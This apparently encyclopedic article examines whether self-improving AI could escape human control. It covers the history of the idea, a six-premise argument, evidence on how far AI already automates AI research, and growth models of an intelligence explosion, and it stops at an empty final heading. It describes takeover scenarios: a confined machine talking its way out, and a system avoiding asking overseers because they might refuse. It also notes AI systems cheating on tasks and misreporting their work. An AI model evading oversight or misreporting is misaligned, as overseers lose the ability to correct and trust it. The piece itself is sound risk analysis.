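# Existential risk from self-improving AI: how human oversight could be lost, and whether energy limits would prevent it

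## The argument and where it came from

Existential risk from self-improving AI is the possibility that AI systems that help build better AI systems will advance faster than people can follow, escape human control, and cause human extinction or some equally permanent loss. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed versions of the idea since the mid-twentieth century. It became a practical question in the 2020s because AI companies now use their own models to develop the next ones. One common objection is that computers run on electricity, so a power shortage, or ultimately the laws of physics, would stop these advances early.

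The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its present sense. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly, and reserved the term for those that threaten everyone and permit no recovery. Such an outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could eventually rebuild. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out at some point whatever happens, so the catastrophe is dying out early. Read literally, Bostrom's wording might also exclude a future in which people vanished and intelligent machines flourished. In the AI debate, the term usually means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

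Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk is the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared beforehand might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time. People who appeal to energy limits are trying to show that an intelligence explosion is likewise impossible.

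### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, raised the prospect of machines taking control on a BBC radio programme. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine to think for you. Near the end, he supposed that such machines existed and considered what would follow. He did not describe machines designing better machines, but he thought they would probably soon outstrip human powers because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

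I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied that step. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

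Later writers often quote the passage without that condition. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), for example, ends its quotation just before the condition. The omission matters because Good relies on the machine itself to supply the method of control. He was not a pessimist, and in his opening line, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he makes human survival depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good (1962) had noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under United Nations control, so that rival machines would not come into conflict.

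Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave a gloomier version of the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He predicted "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had foreseen the runaway but missed its worst consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that confinement would fail because a machine that thought a million times faster than its jailers would have years of subjective time to devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally free it. Built-in rules would also fail, he thought, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competitors would favour unrestricted ones.

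The prison analogy assumes a machine that wants to get out, whereas the point about rules assumes only that developers compete. Vinge also said that if he was wrong, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work it required. That is an early form of the objection that some bottleneck would stop the self-improvement loop.

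In November 1996 a young writer named Eliezer Yudkowsky posted a numerical version of the runaway self-improvement argument to a mailing list. Yudkowsky started from the premise that computer power doubles every two years, then supposed that the researchers responsible were themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, but afterwards the researchers work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The waits add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, so computer power reaches infinity four years after the machines match human researchers. The economist Robin Hanson had already suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same thing as smartness, and that the doubling itself needed a more detailed argument.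 Economists still argue over the same point, using growth equations. The calculation also assumes that every step speeds up with the researchers, but the time needed to build a chip factory or a power station does not shrink at that rate.

Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring about an intelligence explosion. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed a "seed AI" that would enhance itself until it could "decide what to do next". A year later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked how to give such a system benevolent goals. By 2010 the emphasis had shifted to danger. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described their institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

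Bostrom made the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Brundage (2015) reviewed in *Taking superintelligence seriously* as a study of AI's future and its possible risks to civilization. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. In the book, an early AI designs an improved version of itself, the improved version does the same, and the process may continue until it yields a superintelligence, which might then take over. Bostrom's 2002 paper had already described how a superintelligence could do harm without malice if its makers gave it the wrong goal. In the paper's example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

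### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself. A research organisation made up of AI agents, people, automated graders and data centres can therefore improve recursively without any single program rewriting its own code, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states explicitly. Lermen objects to this broader usage in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, arguing that Yudkowsky in 2008 meant an AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on, and that extending the term to all automated AI research changes some of the consequences.

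Authors also disagree about how strong the feedback must be to count as recursive self-improvement. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from 1965 onwards that vary a good deal. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI development, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for development that needs no people. Cunningham quotes Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who calls the fully autonomous version "maximalist" and a compounding speedup of the laboratories' own work "prosaic".

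Recursive self-improvement is already happening on the loosest definition, but not on the strictest, which requires that no human work be needed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said of the strict sense in June 2026, "We are not there yet". Evidence for the loose sense is only weak evidence for the strict one, since AI could do a growing share of the work for years while people continued to supply something essential. The unambiguous name for the strict sense is "full" recursive self-improvement.

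### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues, who work at the research group Forethought, separate three ways in which AI could speed up its own development.

In the software loop, AI uses existing computers to improve AI algorithms, data and code. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes roughly three months. Some improvements, such as fine-tuning a finished model, take much less time.

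In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, so each joule of energy yields more computation. AI would take over the research now done at firms such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the manufacturing equipment. Better chips run more capable AI, which designs even better chips. Factories need many months to adopt a new technology and produce a useful stock of chips.

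The chip production loop is the most physical. AI and robots do all the work of building more chips and the power supply to run them, from mining raw materials to operating the factories. A new chip factory takes years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect automation to reach software first, chip technology next and chip production last, with the earlier loops still running when the later ones start. If better software alone could not sustain an explosion, better or more numerous chips might still produce one, though probably less suddenly. More chips need more electricity, but better software can get more out of the electricity data centres already use, so the software loop would not stop just because the power supply stopped growing.

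### The argument in six premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the intelligence explosion a formal statement in 2010, which Cunningham reproduces. There will be AI of greater than human level; if there is, there will be AI of far greater than human level; so there will be AI of far greater than human level. That conclusion stops at superintelligence and leaves open whether anyone comes to harm. To get from today's laboratories to catastrophe, the argument needs more steps:

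1. **AI can take over AI research.** Systems come to do what researchers and engineers at AI companies do now, including the choice of what to try next.
2. **The loop then accelerates.** Each generation of systems shortens the wait for the next, until years of progress fit into months or less. This is the intelligence explosion.
3. **No bottleneck or energy limit stops it early.** Data, experiments, chips and electricity hold out until AI far exceeds the best human experts.
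4. **People lose the ability to check and correct the systems.** Human oversight means that people can understand, check, correct and stop what an AI system does. It fails in practice, even if the procedures survive on paper.
5. **The systems' goals differ from ours in ways that matter.** They are misaligned, which is to say that they pursue goals other than those their makers intended.
6. **The result is irreversible catastrophe.** People die out, or lose control of their future with no later chance to win it back.

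An argument that depends on six premises is less likely to hold than it seems when told as a story. If someone gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is about 26 percent (0.8⁶). At 50 percent each, it is below 2 percent.

Refuting one premise does not remove every danger. Oversight could erode over decades without an intelligence explosion, and people could do terrible things with AI that obeyed them perfectly. The energy objection works only if the limit takes effect before the systems become dangerous, because a limit far above human ability would leave premises 4 to 6 unaffected.

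Experts disagree about how likely the chain is. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants disagreed widely about the probability of extreme scenarios, but broadly agreed that such scenarios are possible and deserve preparation now. It also warns that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works and can interpret the same evidence in opposite ways.

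### What it means to stop consulting the creators

People sometimes express premise 4 by saying that an AI would cease to consult its creators. The phrase can describe two quite different events.

In one of them, people are no longer consulted because consulting them is slow. Anthropic expects that its engineers will stop writing code and only review it, and that human review will become the bottleneck if they cannot review as fast as its model Claude writes. A company racing its competitors would then have a reason to review less. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to produce fewer outputs that people can read and to leave less time for reading them. Managers would make these decisions, probably in small steps that each looked sensible, and the AI would not need to resist anyone. Good's condition does not protect against this, because even a perfectly docile machine would explain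 how to control it only if somebody took the time to ask.

In the other case, the system avoids asking its makers for permission because they might refuse. This requires much more of the system, which must pursue something its makers might forbid, predict that they would forbid it, and have some way to proceed without them. It does not need to value secrecy for its own sake, since a refusal would hinder almost any goal it had. Toner and colleagues call the risk from misaligned goals more speculative, and describe how AI agents with less human oversight might turn automated research towards their own ends.

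The two events require different evidence and different remedies. A company's own records can show how much work its staff still review, but only tests of a model's behaviour can show whether it evades a likely refusal. A company that has stopped reviewing can slow down and start again, whereas more review helps little against a system that hides what the reviewers would object to. Where review has already lapsed, evasion becomes hard to detect, because a system that avoids asking for permission looks much like one that was never required to ask.

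## How much of AI development AI already does

By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and running many of the experiments, while people still decided which problems to work on. Research on a new model is a cycle in which someone chooses a question, designs an experiment, codes it, runs it, interprets the result and decides what to try next. The first premise of the argument requires AI to take over the whole cycle, but so far it has taken over much more of the coding than of the decisions about what to study. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of how its staff use its own product.

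### Writing the code and running it

In May 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase to Claude, up from the low single digits before it released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The count covers only code accepted into the company's shared software, so it leaves out many scripts and experiments. Anthropic's leaders include those in their estimates and had already put the share at 90 percent or more. In October 2026, a securities filing by the company put the share for September at over 90 percent, but part of the apparent rise since May may come from counting more kinds of code.

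Other companies have published less precise statements, which show how widely they use AI but not how much of the work it does. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and that code-running agents help to train, evaluate and secure its future models. Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task".

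Agents also run the code they write. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave to Claude Code, 76 percent of sessions succeeded in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another instance of Claude. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little explanation, and it tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes. Claude took about two hours to do what would normally take two to three days.

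Anthropic also gives each new model the same small research task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times, though that is not the best a person could eventually do. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative, because every model started with the same code, and the goal and measure of success were fixed in advance.

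METR measures the difficulty of the tasks that AI models can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. A model's "50 percent time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. A model with a twelve-hour horizon has even odds of completing a job that would take a person twelve hours, though it may finish much sooner.

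Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later the best Claude model reached about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours. That last increase was eightfold, or a doubling every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because its tasks were too short to measure more. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that the capabilities are getting harder to measure.

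Passing an automatic test is easier than doing the job well. One study summarised in METR's *Notes* looked at AI-written fixes for real software bugs. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests.

### Designing experiments and interpreting the results

Researchers use "taste" to mean judgement about which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them. Taste is hard to measure separately from coding skill, because a bug in the code can make a good idea look bad.

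*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided this by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test only described experiments and read the resulting reports. A second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks covered subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a finished model, and each allowed 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent and no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. They compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

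The main score compares computing time. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result that the model reached in 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3, for about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost, though the uncertainty is wide because there were only eight tasks (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final result relative to the experts, regardless of the time taken, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, without accelerating.

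Newer models therefore waste far fewer experiments reaching a result, but their final results are improving at the same rate as before. Saving experiments is still valuable to a company that is short of chips. However, the tasks were easy to verify and gave quick feedback, which a full training run does not. Jaffe and Sherburn also supplied the research problem. Anthropic did the same in an April 2026 safety project in which Claude agents designed every experiment themselves.

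Agents look weaker when they have to judge their own ideas. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a recent paper, proposed five cheap follow-up experiments, predicted each result and picked a favourite. Their predictions were better than a simple base rate, but reading and searching for themselves did not measurably improve the predictions. Their pick matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have. Teams of agents did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than a single agent.

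### Deciding what to do next

Anthropic tested this kind of decision using records of its researchers working with Claude. It picked 129 moments, from sessions between January and March 2026, when a researcher had started what turned out to be a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate instance of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It favored the model's step 51 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

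Those percentages overstate how well the models compare with researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly. It ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. A researcher mid-session doesn't know which kind of moment it is. If the two kinds were equally common, a model that scored 64 percent on one and 20 percent on the other would win about 42 percent overall. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either number alone, because the models faced the same situations.

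How well an AI chooses research questions is even harder to score, because experts disagree about what makes a good one. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which is separate from TasteVal, uses 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers chose the proposal they preferred in each pair, and other researchers agree with those choices about 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed about 60 percent of the time at its highest reasoning effort, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

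The companies do not seem to leave such choices to AI yet. In a risk assessment cited in *rTaste*, METR examined how four leading laboratories use agents internally and found no sign that any laboratory left its research agenda or budget to them. Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing which problems matter, knowing which results to trust and recognising a dead end. AI also falls short in more routine work. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

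These remaining human tasks may be the ones that matter most, and without them Claude may be only a capable assistant. Anthropic argues that Claude can still speed up research because big ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude does that sort of work well. Even if Claude never acquired good research taste, each researcher could direct far more work than before. This argument is a reasonable case for faster progress, but full recursive self-improvement would also require AI to direct the research.

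### Why more output is not the same as faster progress

Anthropic has tried to estimate how much of the whole AI development cycle Claude handles. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. These figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if the ratings are right, Claude probably took over the easiest work first, and the remaining work could still limit how fast development proceeds.

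The figures for code are more dramatic but less reliable. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 8 times the 2024 level, and the October filing put code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times that level. If the two figures count the same thing, output rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, and it is hard to believe that useful work grew that much. Anthropic said that even the factor of 8 almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

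One reason is that when code is easier to produce, people commission work they would otherwise have done without. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic lists the fixes among work that would not otherwise have happened, so they didn't save the company four years on anything it had planned to do. Using standard economic assumptions, Thomas Kwa of METR concluded from an eightfold increase in code that coding agents had plausibly made individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive.

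Surveys of researchers do not reliably measure how much AI adds to their output. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier staff survey, used in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic's summary of that survey had counted a missing answer as a "no".

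Even a perfectly accurate report of personal speedup would overstate the effect on AI progress, because researchers' labour is only one of the things that progress depends on. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double:

- Capability grows with computing power as well as with better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
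- Better algorithms take experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which is compatible with progress having only doubled. This calculation depends on Cotra's simplifying assumption that labour and experiments are equally important.

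### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence that the pace of progress has doubled is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked on it for eleven weeks, had access to internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer to 1.3 or 3 times.

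Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

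METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. METR also found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a report for the Associated Press (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, where Anthropic's researchers had seen only "signs of life". Chan, Winter and their co-authors likewise judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion.

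Outsiders cannot verify much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR took no payment, and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company.

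At least one figure the public had previously heard was too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

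Whether AI caused the acceleration is harder to assess than the acceleration itself. After METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had gone through a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. These models learn by reinforcement to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that doubling to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models also show a single doubling, in late 2025, possibly because Anthropic began large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

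The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits that explanation, and the material Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for crediting AI. The public evidence for a faster pace at Anthropic is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular cause. It does count against another sceptical reading, that Mythos was a one-off jump and the old pace then resumed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that this reading no longer fits the data once the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

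### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different sign of acceleration, the record of its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the record as measured on a fixed sample of the company's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since got below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

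*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

That does not mean OpenAI's models are getting better seven times as fast. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Two broader indices of capability show no such break in the trend. METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch is that models differ in how well they use additional output when they work on a problem (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

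AI assistance may not be the reason for the break either. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. If so, ordinary human research, applied late and with plenty of spare computing power, could have produced the whole break. gw considers this the explanation to beat but does not claim to have proved it. On this account, the fall in loss should slow again once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of further advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027.

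## When a self-improvement loop speeds up and when it fades

Anthropic has probably doubled its pace of progress, but that can happen without a self-improvement loop. AI companies keep adding researchers and chips, and a new technique can raise the pace for a while. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. But an intelligence explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, even if nobody adds people or chips.

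Whether a self-improvement loop speeds up or fades depends on two opposing effects. Better AI can do more research, but further improvements take more work as the easy ideas run out. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI, so the same computers can then run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress fades because each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps growing.

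If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the waits are 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and they total less than eight months no matter how many doublings follow. If the number of papers exactly doubles each time, every wait lasts two months and growth is steady.

### The growth equation

The same idea can be written as an equation for algorithmic efficiency, A. If a new method reaches a given level of capability with half the computation, A has doubled. The speed at which A rises, dA/dt, depends on how high A already is:

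dA/dt = k · A^p

The constant k sets the starting speed, and the exponent p measures how much past improvement helps or hinders further improvement. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate g, which is the pace of progress in proportional terms:

g = k · A^(p − 1)

- If p is below 1, g falls as A rises. A keeps growing, but progress fades.
- If p is exactly 1, g never changes and A grows exponentially.
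- If p is above 1, g rises with A, and progress speeds itself up.

From a starting pace g₀, the pace after t years is:

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (p − 1) · g₀ · t)

A growth rate of 1.8 a year multiplies A by about six each year, which is close to recent estimates for AI software. Starting there, and counting today's pace as 1, the pace develops like this:

| Time | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
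| 6 months | 0.85 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 0.74 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 18 months | 0.65 | 1 | 9.2 |
| 5 years | 0.36 | 1 | no value |

With p = 1.33, the pace reaches ten times today's shortly after 18 months, by which time A has grown about a thousandfold. It reaches a hundred times today's only eight weeks later. Soon after that the formula reaches infinity, so the table has no value for year five.

A fading loop can still change a great deal. With p = 0.8, the pace falls to about a third of its starting value in five years, but A still grows about 170-fold, compared with about 8,000-fold at a steady pace.

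Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field believes the infinity will really happen. Exponential growth describes the start of many processes that later level off, and Ord thinks accelerating growth could be useful in the same way, fitting well over a large range of capabilities before some limit takes over. For example, the economist Michael Kremer found that the growth rate of the human population had risen roughly in proportion to its size over the last million years, which corresponds to p = 2. This pattern ended in the twentieth century, when birth rates fell.

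Ord also shows that A can eventually grow faster than any exponential and still be finite at every future time, as it does if dA/dt is proportional to A · log A. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew. Reaching infinity would also require the generation time, the length of one round of the loop, to shrink towards zero. So someone can reject the infinity as absurd and still expect very rapid acceleration.

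### Where the exponent comes from

Most estimates of p rely on a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ (delta) is its basic productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. Twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast at λ = 1, but only 1.4 times as fast at λ = 0.5, because they repeat one another's work and spend more time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve.

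If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers will produce ever slower proportional growth. In Jones's model, the economy keeps growing because better technology supports a larger population, which includes more researchers. Automated researchers could multiply far faster than human ones. According to Chan and colleagues, at today's rate of efficiency gains, a fully automated research workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

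Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, C. Research labour is then L = C · A, because doubling efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

Since δ and C do not change, they make up the constant k of the earlier equation, and p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty.

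Economists usually express this condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Both r and p are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values can differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, for example, r is 2 but p is only 1.3. Confusingly, Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, while most other writers use it for the ratio. The ratio shows whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference, λ − β.

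Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, in which each doubling of computer power took half as long as the last, corresponds to λ = 1 (nobody duplicates work) and β = 0 (ideas never get harder to find), so p = 2. Hanson objected that getting smarter might become harder, which would mean β is above zero. With λ still at 1, the loop would fade only if β were above 1.

The substitution L = C · A treats better algorithms as a way to run more AI researchers, not smarter ones. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", and considers it something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. If companies instead use better algorithms to train more capable systems, the model applies only if research labour still rises in proportion to A. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable. It may be too cautious, because even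 an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. If effort doubled while A quadrupled, r would be about 2. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this the conventional way to infer whether the loop would explode.

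*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied it to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Its central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 in two of the fields. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1.

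Ho and Whitfill do not put much trust in these numbers. Counting papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from others. The transformer, for instance, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision. To measure progress, they had only an average rate of improvement in algorithms, not a year-by-year record. Jones's model also describes economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the number of researchers by orders of magnitude within a few years.

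They also estimated r from OpenAI's spending and staff between 2022 and 2025. Its computing budget grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year and its staff by about 2.3. With computing weighted at two thirds, roughly its share of the research budget, total effort grew slightly more than threefold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold, so r is just under 1. If an explosion had to run on a fixed supply of computing power for experiments, one simple correction would cut all their estimates to a third, putting them all below 1.

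Forethought had gathered older estimates from a broader set of fields, with central values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. It raised its guess for AI to between 1 and 4 because the older estimates leave out improvements made after training and gains in what AI can do. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of hardware.

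Computing power has also kept growing throughout the history of AI. Chan and colleagues point out that some algorithms help much more at large scale. The transformer, for example, gives large gains when a company trains with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains otherwise. Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore have come from more chips, in which case r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

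Together, these estimates make it plausible that r is above 1, but they do not establish it. Whatever r is today, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits.

### The five-week calculation

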